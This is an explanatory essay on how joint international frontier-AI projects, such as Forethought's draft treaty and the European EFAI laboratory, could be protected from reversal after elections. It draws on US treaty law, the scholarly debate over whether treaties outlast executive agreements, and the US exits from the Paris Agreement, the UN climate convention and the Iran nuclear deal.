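# Protecting joint AI project commitments against domestic political reversal

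## What is a joint AI project, and how can an election undo a country's part in it?

In a joint AI project, several states fund, govern and share the development of advanced AI. Today, private companies build the most capable ("frontier") models. Advocates of a joint project usually cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states run near Geneva, or ITER, the fusion reactor that a group of states is building in France. Both have outlasted many of the governments that joined them. An AI project would have to do the same, and any member state might elect a government that wants to leave. A political reversal is a change of government or legislative majority that ends a state's participation or leaves it in name only.

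The first argument for pooling resources is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training one frontier model cost $10–100 million and expected this to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The chip cluster used for training typically costs about ten times as much as the training itself. Beyond a certain point, only the largest companies and a few governments can afford this.

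### Who would pay, govern and host

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Its appendix contains a draft treaty. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain.

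Members would fund the project by buying equity. The United States would take 52%, and the other eight founders would together take 15%. Countries and companies that join later could buy another 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Decisions such as when to deploy a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. One or more private companies would build the project under contract, and half the data centres would be in the United States. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026), which introduces a set of related notes, describes most of the material as work in progress that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue.

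Belfield would give the allies less power. His closest analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the United States and a set of paying allies. Allied governments and Western technology companies would share the cost of the clusters. The clusters would be in the United States, making it the host state (the one on whose territory the facilities stand), and its security services would guard them. Washington would probably consult the others and then decide, because most voting rules risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Washington would stay considerate of the allies because they could always leave. Making it harder to leave would therefore weaken the main check the junior partners have in this design. Belfield also rates the allied project as less feasible than either a private or a purely national one.

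Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, describes a looser and more cosmopolitan version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. In his "CERN for AI", a small but growing coalition of countries and companies would pool its resources in one civilian project. The coalition would first build very secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, then scale AI well beyond human ability, and finally distribute the results around the world. He favours a single project because he thinks a developer far ahead of everyone else can take its time. He leaves open the legal status, the voting rules and the terms on which members would sell what they invent. He suggests releasing useful spin-offs early to maintain support, so that the public benefits before the project is finished.

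In both Forethought's plan and Belfield's, the United States is the largest payer, the main host and the dominant decision-maker. A US election could therefore end the project, while an election in New Zealand would cause only minor disruption.

### Laboratory or inspectorate?

Some people who fear advanced AI oppose the CERN idea. They argue that the world is short of enforcement and political will, and that more research would not provide either. They expect the joint laboratory that governments might realistically fund to be one more developer, starting well behind the companies. A pause followed by a merger of the leading companies into one project might reduce the danger, but they think this version is the least likely to happen. They would prefer a treaty that bans the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which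 monitors civilian nuclear material.

Belfield wants such an agency too. In his scheme, it would align national rules and monitor compliance, and states outside the system would lose access to advanced chips. It could also oversee the joint project, so he sees the agency and the project as compatible.

The objection is a strong one against a catch-up laboratory, but a new government can leave an inspectorate too. If it does, the other members can no longer monitor what that state is doing, whereas if it leaves a joint project, they may lose its money, its chips and the building they all work in.

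### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has joined a project to build frontier AI with other states. Their agreements with each other are mostly to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a dialogue would meet by November. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that at the same summit Donald Trump declared his opposition to any "globalist" regulation of the technology. He also told Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness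 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, a commitment that depends on who holds office.

Other governments have produced declarations. In November about half a dozen states and ten AI companies endorsed the voluntary Paris call for AI safety and security, which covers independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when they go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). A week later the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chain security and agreed to set up working groups (News, *US,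 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

In July, 29 countries took a more institutional step by signing an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the signatories and reports that China describes the organisation's purpose as cooperation and global governance. That purpose is different from building a frontier model together.

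The closest thing to a joint AI project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents the launch as historic. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start in the second quarter of 2027.

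The details are more modest. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven states plan a consortium that would pool public computing capacity and own a non-profit laboratory. They are still studying whether to supply 100 million hours of computing time a year on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, compared with the tens of millions Belfield estimates for a frontier data centre in 2030.

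So governments have agreed to set up a joint laboratory, though one far smaller than the projects Forethought and Belfield have in mind. The public half of it is also not yet settled. Each state has to approve its membership of the consortium through its own national procedures. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the consortium and the body that will run the laboratory are both still in preparation, so a government that changed its mind now would have very little to withdraw from.

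Most of these arrangements are political commitments, which do not bind states under international law, so a new government can drop one without breaching that law. The United States has three main ways to make a binding agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting before the president can ratify it. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary act of Congress, and a sole executive agreement rests on the president's authority alone.

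### Four ways to undo a country's part

Formal withdrawal is the visible way to end a country's part in a project. The government announces that it is leaving, and its membership ends after a notice period, as happened when the United States left the Paris climate agreement. A founding agreement can slow this down with a minimum term, during which no member may leave, or a charge for leaving.

A quieter way for a country to undo its part is to stop funding the project while remaining a member. American law makes this easy, because an authorization only creates a programme or permits spending on it. The money comes from a separate appropriation, usually for one year at a time. Congress once cut the American contribution to ITER this way while the country stayed a member.

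A government can also remain a member without doing its part. The United States never left the World Trade Organization, but it blocked new appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. An AI project would offer many opportunities for this. Members of big scientific projects often contribute equipment or services from their own industry instead of cash, and equipment can arrive late or in poor condition. EFAI's public share would consist of computing time, which a hostile minister could provide in full on the country's slowest processors. Libnanews points out that the usefulness of this time depends on which machines the states offer and whether they can group enough of them for the largest experiments.

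Finally, a government can let a fixed-term agreement lapse, which requires no decision. The current trade truce between the United States and China, for example, ends on 10 January 2027 unless it is extended. Any AI agreement with a fixed term lets an unenthusiastic government do the same, without having to defend a withdrawal in public.

### Why doubt about one member costs all of them

Joint AI projects face what economists call a commitment problem. Members pay to buy chips, build power supplies and move scientists before they see the benefits, and most of that spending is hard to recover if the project collapses. A country deciding whether to join therefore has to guess what its partners' next governments will do, because today's ministers cannot guarantee it.

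Even if every member is fairly reliable, the combined risk that one will leave can be enough to keep a country from joining. Suppose a country must pay 10 now for a share that will be worth 15 if the project is completed and 3 if an essential member drops out. If *p* is the chance of completion, joining is worthwhile only when 15*p* + 3(1 − *p*) is more than 10, which means *p* must be above about 58%. Suppose also that each essential member is 80% likely to stay, independently of the others. With one such member, the country should join. With two, the chance that both stay is 64%, and joining is still just worthwhile. With three, the chance that all stay is 51%, and the country should not join. The project then fails even though no member has left or threatened to.

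Real governments have choices in between, such as joining but contributing less, or holding back the people and equipment they would least like to lose. They can also learn from history. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that the United States denied them access to the weapon after the war.

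Forethought's plan addresses part of this danger. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that the United States could not simply seize the finished AI. These are good defences against seizure, but they would help much less if the country supplying 52% of the capital lost interest, because they cannot replace its money. Forethought's draft treaty also has no article on withdrawal.

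Paying in stages helps somewhat, because each country has less at risk at any moment. Forethought proposes selling part of the equity in instalments as training runs grow, and Belfield proposes starting with a pilot and scaling up only if it succeeds. But every new stage requires a new decision, which a newly elected government may be the one to make.

The alternative is entrenchment, which means arranging a decision so that later majorities find it unusually hard or damaging to undo. A project might have legal personality, meaning that it can own property, make contracts and bring claims in its own name. The chips would then belong to the project and not to a member that leaves. Or the project might promise each member an industrial return, meaning contracts for the member's firms in proportion to what it pays, so that cancelling the project would mean losing jobs at home.

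### Four years is a long time in AI

Most of the countries named in these plans hold elections every four or five years, and sometimes sooner. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, one American presidential term apart. By Belfield's figures, it used 10,000 times as much computing power to train the later model. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. Spread evenly over those seven years, that would mean a doubling roughly every six months, or an increase of nearly 200-fold over a four-year term and about 700-fold over a five-year one. A model trained with 200 times as much computing power is not 200 times as capable, but it does cost more to train.

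This means a government elected halfway through may inherit something very different from what its predecessor signed, and it might have honest reasons to reconsider. A project that still has to be set up probably can't finish before the next election. Belfield warned that institutions of this kind may take years or decades to build, and that companies would already have ordered the leading chips while governments were still planning their pilot. EFAI is due to open in the second quarter of 2027, and France elects Emmanuel Macron's successor that same spring. The private partners' pledge alone runs for five years.

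A state would also find it harder to return to an AI project than to a fusion project. After one electoral term of neglect, a fusion reactor would be much the same, though probably behind schedule, while an AI project on Belfield's curve would have clusters nearly 200 times the size of those the state left four years earlier.

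## Is a ratified treaty harder to undo than an executive agreement?

Forethought wrote its plan for a joint AI project as a draft treaty, the obvious form for a promise that has to last. A treaty is the hardest kind of promise to make in the United States, but that doesn't necessarily make it the hardest to undo. The difficulty of undoing it matters most for the United States, which would pay the largest share of the project's costs.

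### Four ways for the United States to join

A president has four instruments for taking the country into a joint project:

| Instrument | How the United States makes it | How the United States ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, and the president then ratifies it | The president gives notice to the other parties; some scholars think Congress or the Senate must agree first |
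| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress authorize or approve it by ordinary law | The president gives notice; scholars disagree about whether the president may do so alone, and the law stays in place until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president makes it alone, using the president's own constitutional powers | The president gives notice |
| Political commitment | The president or a government department agrees a text with a foreign counterpart | The government stops doing what it promised |

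On most accounts, the president's own powers cover only discrete matters such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*). A president would struggle to justify joint ownership of data centres under those powers, and would need Congress to fund it anyway.

Congress usually approves congressional-executive agreements before anyone has negotiated them. It passes a law that authorizes agreements of a certain type, and presidents can then use that law for decades without another vote. American food aid agreements work like this. Much more rarely, Congress votes on a finished text, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and for the agreement that created the World Trade Organization.

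Under international law, the first three instruments are all treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the parties call it. If the United States broke its promise to Japan, Japan would have the same legal complaint whether 67 senators had approved the promise or none had. Any extra protection from a Senate vote therefore has to come from American law or politics.

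### Who may take the country out?

The US Constitution has a rule for making treaties but none for leaving them. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, and the courts have let them, as Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*. When Jimmy Carter ended the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan without the approval of Congress, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without deciding who was right, and no line of reasoning won a majority. Four justices thought the dispute was for politicians to settle. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early for a court to step in because Congress had not formally opposed the president.

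In 2001, George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Representative Dennis Kucinich sued, and a district court dismissed that case too, because it raised a political question that courts cannot resolve.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under section 313 of its Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018), a president may withdraw from a treaty without the Senate if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and Congress has not already limited it. The Justice Department takes a broader view of the president's power, and has objected even to a law that only required the president to wait before withdrawing.

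Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees with all of this. He proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement should require approval comparable to that needed to join it. A president who wanted to leave a treaty would need the approval of either Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Nevitt and Patel find the theory compelling but note that it is untested. Even under this rule, a party that won the presidency and firm control of both houses could take the country out of a joint project without the opposition, because the approval of Congress would be enough.

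If a court ever decided the question, it would probably turn to Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action, the least when acting against Congress's will, and an uncertain amount in a "zone of twilight" where Congress has not taken a position. Defenders of a treaty would cite the Senate's original approval as proof that the president was defying Congress by withdrawing. The president's lawyers would reply that an old vote to join is weak evidence that today's Congress wants to stay. Nevitt and Patel think the president would have the stronger argument unless Congress had objected clearly and recently.

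In practice, therefore, a president alone can end a treaty that needed the approval of 67 senators. Donald Trump did this in January 2026 with the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously.

The Restatement's first condition might make a difference to an AI project, though. Most agreements include a withdrawal clause, which makes it easy for a president to leave lawfully. Forethought's draft treaty has no such clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot normally leave a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A president who left anyway might be breaking international law and exceeding the powers that the Restatement describes. But courts declined to hear Goldwater and Kucinich, and they might decline to hear this complaint too.

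### Do treaties last longer?

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) examines how long 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012 lasted. It uses survival analysis, which can account for agreements still in force when the study ended. Medical researchers developed the method to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The paper treats an agreement as having ended when it no longer appears in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list.

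Treaties and executive agreements tend to cover different subjects and involve different countries, so Nyarko controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president in office and how far control of the government was split between parties. Treaties still lasted significantly longer. In any given year, a treaty was less likely than an executive agreement to drop out of the list. Nyarko concludes that without treaties, American policymakers would lose a way to show other countries how serious a promise is.

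There are good reasons to doubt that the treaties lasted because of their legal form. If legal form was the cause, the members of a joint AI project should certainly insist on a treaty.

The most damaging objection is that many of the agreements ended by design. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, points out that Nyarko did not control for how long each agreement was supposed to last. She gives the example of four food aid agreements that the United States and Taiwan concluded between 1957 and 1967, changing the farm products and quantities each time. The cooperation continued throughout, but a study like Nyarko's would count each expired agreement as a failure.

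Koremenos also draws on a random sample of the world's agreements that she had assembled for earlier work, which included 76 to which the United States was a party. Among these, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with something unpredictable, such as commodity prices. The differences were statistically significant despite the small sample. Nyarko may therefore have compared executive agreements that were often due to expire on a set date with treaties that often had no end date.

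He answers that negotiators may choose a short term partly because they doubt each other's reliability. That must sometimes be true, but Swaine replies in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that nobody knows how often, or which side is doubted. For food aid, the price of cotton seems to explain the short terms better than worry about the next American president does.

Swaine also objects that an agreement can drop out of *Treaties in Force* because the other country left or because both countries replaced it with something better, neither of which makes the United States unreliable. An agreement can also stay on the list for years after one side has started to violate it or everyone has forgotten about it. The United States is still a member of the World Trade Organization, so its years of blocking the appointment of WTO judges would not count against it in a study of this type. If Congress stopped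 funding a joint AI project, that would not count against the United States either, as long as it had not formally left.

### The treaties that presidents choose

Even a study that fixed all of these problems would face selection bias, because presidents choose which agreements to send to the Senate. Swaine suggests that they may prefer a treaty when they are reasonably confident of winning the vote. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a successful treaty almost always has support in both parties before it is ratified. An agreement with that much support would probably last a long time even as an executive agreement.

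Presidents may also choose the treaty form for agreements that demand little. In his *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”* (2019), Cohen discusses a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which the Obama administration promoted as reflecting existing US law. The administration sent that convention to the Senate as a treaty and failed to get it through, but it did not ask for a Senate vote on the much more demanding Paris climate agreement or the Iran nuclear deal. Koremenos observes that several of the human rights treaties the United States has ratified are open-ended and so vague that they require very little change in behaviour. A country can easily keep such promises indefinitely. A joint AI project would cost its members billions of dollars, so the survival rate of vague human rights treaties is weak evidence that a treaty would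 protect it.

Cohen notes that, in Nyarko's results, congressional-executive agreements that Congress approved after negotiation may last about as long as treaties, while those that rest on an earlier, general authorization end sooner. This fits Koremenos's explanation, since a president with a standing authorization can let an agreement expire and negotiate a new one without going back to Congress. It also fits the idea that a vote on the actual text is a sign of durable support, whether in the Senate alone or in both houses. The evidence is thin because Congress approved few of these agreements after negotiation, but it suggests that whether legislators voted on the specific project matters more than whether the agreement is called a treaty.

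Nyarko's study is good evidence that American treaties tend to remain in force, but much weaker evidence that the president could make a shaky agreement stable by turning it into a treaty.

### Would an ordinary law hold a president better?

Contrary to the usual ranking, some scholars think treaties are easier to undo than congressional-executive agreements. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should use these agreements for nearly everything it now does by treaty. She expected that presidents would generally find them harder to withdraw from without Congress. The intuition is that such an agreement rests on a law, which a president cannot repeal.

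Hathaway also pointed out, in Swaine's summary, that many treaties have no effect inside the United States until Congress passes a separate law to implement them, which it may never do. An AI project would probably need quite a lot of domestic law, for example to exempt its chips from export controls or to protect its staff from lawsuits. The Senate could approve a treaty with 67 votes, and the House of Representatives, which had no say in approving it, could then fail to pass the implementing law. With a congressional-executive agreement, both houses could approve the project and change the law in a single vote.

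The claim about withdrawal is more doubtful. Nyarko reports that Jean Galbraith, another law professor, and Koremenos both point to exit clauses. Koremenos found such clauses in 70% of a random sample of agreements. If an agreement lets any member leave after giving notice, a president can use that clause regardless of how Congress approved the agreement.

Curtis Bradley, of the University of Chicago, has challenged Hathaway's claim on legal grounds. He regards treaties and congressional-executive agreements as largely interchangeable. If he is right, it is hard to see why a president would need permission to withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement but not from a treaty.

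The executive branch agrees with Bradley, and its view matters a great deal when the courts won't intervene. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department advised that he could withdraw from NAFTA by himself, even though it was a congressional-executive agreement that both houses had approved. Trump renegotiated NAFTA instead, so the advice was never tested.

Hathaway's argument applies better to a project's domestic legislation than to US membership. A president who withdrew from the project would still have to persuade Congress to repeal any laws it had passed for the project, or find a way around them. This would be awkward, but it would not restore US membership.

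### What a Senate vote tells the other members

Even if a treaty gives no extra legal protection, it might still be evidence to the other members that the president intends to keep the agreement. A president who wants a treaty has to spend time on it, make concessions to senators and risk a public defeat, and a president who does not intend to keep the agreement has little reason to do this. John Setear and Lisa Martin developed this signalling argument in the early 2000s.

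Ratification can signal that a president intends to keep an agreement. Suppose getting a treaty through the Senate takes 5 units of political effort and signing an executive agreement takes 1. The agreement is worth 8 units to a president who plans to keep it and 3 to one who plans to drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Only the first president would seek ratification, but both would sign an executive agreement, so other countries couldn't infer from the signature whether the president planned to keep it. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists signalling among the reasons negotiators might want a binding agreement.

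If foreign governments really read treaties in this way, they should often ask for them. Scholars usually cite three cases in which they did, and Swaine shows that none of them is very convincing:

- For the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union, in the 1970s, it was the US Senate that insisted on a treaty.
- For the nuclear arms treaty that George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002, the Russians demanded a binding agreement, but it was again American senators who demanded a treaty.
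- The Philippines did want the US Senate to vote on a new agreement about American military bases. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate then rejected the agreement.

Swaine also doubts that other states usually know which route a president will take before they commit, especially when many countries are negotiating at once. The founders of an AI project could avoid this uncertainty by refusing to pay until the Senate had voted.

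A larger problem for anyone worried about elections is that the signal Setear and Martin describe is only about the president who sends it. Britain and Japan would learn that the current president is serious, but they need to know whether the next one will be. A president's effort on a treaty helps them mainly if it goes into winning over senators from the other party, who may be in power when payments are due.

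### Promises that need no vote

Presidents have moved away from all three binding instruments. Bradley and colleagues report that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Joe Biden sent three in his first two years. Executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. When a congressional committee asked John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he said "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

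Non-binding political commitments have taken their place. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 of them, partly by demanding records from over twenty federal agencies. Although their collection is incomplete, the non-binding agreements in it were beginning to outnumber the binding ones by 2016. Officials and scholars in most of the other countries they surveyed had noticed the same trend. In Mexico, about 70% of the agreements sent to the foreign ministry for review are now non-binding.

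Governments like political commitments because they are easy to make. A president can make one on practically any subject without asking Congress, and there is little paperwork. An official at the Federal Trade Commission explained that the State Department approves drafts by email, sometimes after asking for "shall" to be changed to "intend to". A government can quickly join a commitment like the declaration on AI supply chain security, which the United States and nine partners signed in 2026, and abandon it just as quickly.

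Officials also tend to expect that leaving a political commitment will damage their country's reputation less than leaving a binding agreement would. About two-thirds of the more formal non-binding agreements in the collection contain a termination or withdrawal clause, even though either side could leave without one.

Some political commitments have lasted anyway. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the world's largest regional security organisation, grew out of the non-binding Helsinki Accords of 1975. Members can stay in such a body for decades if they find it useful. But it mainly gives governments a place to talk, whereas an AI project would require them to keep paying for chips.

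Governments can also combine binding and non-binding agreements. A Defense Department official told Bradley and colleagues that the department signs one binding agreement on matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding documents for particular programmes. A joint AI project could do the same, with a binding agreement on who owns the data centres and the model, and non-binding documents on each training run. New governments could then change the research plan without renegotiating ownership.

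A commitment that nobody has read is also easy to drop. Since September 2023, US law has required the government to publish many of its non-binding agreements as well as its binding ones. They must appear online within 120 days of taking effect (Bloomberg Law, *State Department Sued Over International Agreement Disclosures*, 2026). The Lawfare Institute, a non-profit publisher, alleges that the State Department stopped complying in July 2025 after cutting staff (Wilczynski, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, 2026). The court has not ruled on this allegation, but on 31 August 2026 it rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss the case (Anderson, *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, 2026).

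Even full compliance would leave a large gap, because the law exempts non-binding agreements that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies make under their own authority. These agencies would probably guard an AI project in the United States. The public might never learn of a memorandum between them and their foreign counterparts, so voters would not know if a later government abandoned it.

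### Britain and South Africa

Most of the other countries in Forethought's plan have parliamentary systems, where the government normally controls a majority of the legislature. Courts in two such systems have been much more willing than American courts to decide who has the authority to withdraw a country from an agreement.

British ministers can normally leave treaties on their own authority. After the 2016 referendum, the government planned to give notice of leaving the European Union without new legislation. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, sued, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament because leaving would change domestic law and remove rights that Parliament had created. An AI agreement that gave people and companies rights under British law would have a better claim to this protection than one that only committed the government to buy computing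 time.

The ruling did not keep Britain in the European Union. Parliament passed the law, and the government gave notice nine weeks after losing the case.

South Africa's government had announced in 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, also without asking parliament first. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that the withdrawal notice was unconstitutional and ordered the government to revoke it, which it did the following month. The governing party had a comfortable majority and could have asked parliament to approve a new notice straight away, as the British government did, but it delayed and South Africa stayed in the court.

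## What do the US exits from the climate agreements and the Iran nuclear deal show?

Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice, given notice that it is leaving the UN climate convention, and ended its part in the nuclear deal with Iran. Earlier presidents had made these agreements in three different legal forms, so they are a useful test of whether an agreement's legal form can stop a president from leaving. Because the cases cover only one president and two subjects, they can show that a form failed, but not how often it would fail.

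| Agreement | Instrument | Route in | Route out | Time to leave | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | Obama (2016) and Biden (2021) accepted it without a Senate vote | Notice to the UN | One year after notice, which a country can give only after three years of membership | 30 days, but only for a member of the climate convention |
| UN climate convention | Ratified treaty | The Senate approved it and George H. W. Bush ratified it (1992) | Notice to the UN | One year after notice, with the same three-year minimum | 90 days, if the president needs no new Senate vote |
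| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Obama agreed to it and Congress failed to block it (2015) | A presidential announcement (2018) | No notice; the last sanctions returned within 180 days | No fixed procedure; talks on a return failed |

### Paris: in, out, in and out again

Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and is supposed to raise it every five years. Barack Obama's administration accepted the agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate to approve it.

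The design of the agreement made this possible. In 1992, when the Senate was considering the earlier climate convention, the first Bush administration promised to bring any later agreement with binding emissions targets back to the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* (2010). The national targets under Paris are not binding. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, explains in Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) that Obama relied on the lack of binding obligations to argue that the Senate did not need to vote. Others argue that Paris only elaborates a treaty the Senate had already approved.

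Avoiding the Senate meant giving up binding targets in the Paris Agreement, because they would have needed 67 votes that Obama had little hope of finding. The founders of a joint AI project would find it hard to give up binding commitments, because the project could not order chips years ahead if each member decided for itself how much to pay.

Paris also slows down departures by requiring a country to have been a member for three years before it can give notice, and then to wait another year before it leaves. The agreement took effect for the United States on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump won his first election. In June 2017 he announced that the United States would leave and would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. That August, the United States told the UN that it intended to withdraw as soon as it was eligible, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws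 from Paris Agreement*. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, submitted the formal notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the rule allowed (United Nations, 2019). The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election that Trump lost to Joe Biden.

Biden reversed the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on the day he took office. His *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America* (2021) is a single sentence with a date and a signature. Membership resumed 30 days later, on 19 February 2021, according to UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021). The United States had been outside the agreement for 107 days.

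Trump's second exit from the Paris Agreement took effect one year and a week after his inauguration, compared with more than three years and nine months for the first. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *Paris Agreement*, 2025).

The same three-year minimum applied before both exits, but the US had joined at different points in the presidential term. Obama joined at the end of his presidency, so most of the minimum fell in Trump's term. Biden rejoined at the start of his, so the minimum had run out by February 2024, while he was still president. A minimum term can restrain the next president only if it lasts past the next inauguration, which requires either joining late in a presidential term or setting a longer minimum.

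### The treaty that nobody opposed

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change had much stronger support. Bush signed it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The Senate approved it on 7 October, and six days later he announced that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it (Bush, *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*, 1992).

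Carbon Brief gives the vote as 92–0, while Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* describes a voice vote with no opposition. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), supports neither. Wendell Ford asked for a division vote, in which senators stand to be counted and nobody records their names. The presiding officer then announced that two-thirds had voted in favour, without giving a number.

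The speeches help explain why approval was so easy. Mitch McConnell and Trent Lott, both Republicans, supported the convention because it did not commit the country to any emissions target. McConnell had also obtained a public assurance from Claiborne Pell, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, that a binding target would need a new Senate vote. Pell wanted negotiations on binding targets to begin at once and supported the convention as a first step. Biden, then a senator, complained that "the treaty mandates only good intentions" but supported it too.

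So the senators agreed on a text while disagreeing about what should come next. This is a good way to win votes, but the resulting agreement can be shallow. A joint AI project could win similar support by postponing decisions about its budget and how its model would be used, then lose that support when the members had to make those decisions.

The size of the 1992 majority did not visibly protect the convention in 2026. On 7 January, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the convention. For UN bodies, his memorandum defined withdrawal as ceasing to participate or provide funding, as far as the law allowed, which left some doubt about whether the United States would formally leave. Trump confirmed on 27 February that it would. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and the United States remains a party until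 then. No other country has left the convention.

The United States had already stopped acting like a member by the time it gave notice. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual climate summit and did not submit a mandatory report on its emissions. It also stopped paying its contribution, which usually covers about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat. Paul Watkinson, a veteran French climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that formal withdrawal would not change what the country was likely to do. The one-year notice period has kept the United States formally a party to the convention, but it has not kept the country participating or contributing funds.

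Leaving the UN climate convention also makes it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join Paris. Biden could rejoin Paris in 2021 with a signature, but the next president who wants to rejoin must first find a lawful way back into the convention, which the Senate approved in 1992.

### The deal with Iran

The Iran deal consisted of political commitments and had the weakest legal form of the three. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. That November, the State Department told Pompeo, then a member of the House of Representatives, that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

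In March 2015, before the negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators opposed to the deal sent Iran's leaders an open letter, organised by Tom Cotton, warning that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Congress then gave itself a limited role. Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of May 2015, Obama had to submit the deal to Congress and wait for a review period to end before lifting the sanctions Congress had imposed. To stop him, both houses would have had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which he could veto. He therefore needed 34 senators to sustain a veto, about half the 67 he would have needed for a treaty. In September, 42 senators blocked a final vote on the resolution, and the deal went ahead although majorities in both houses opposed it.

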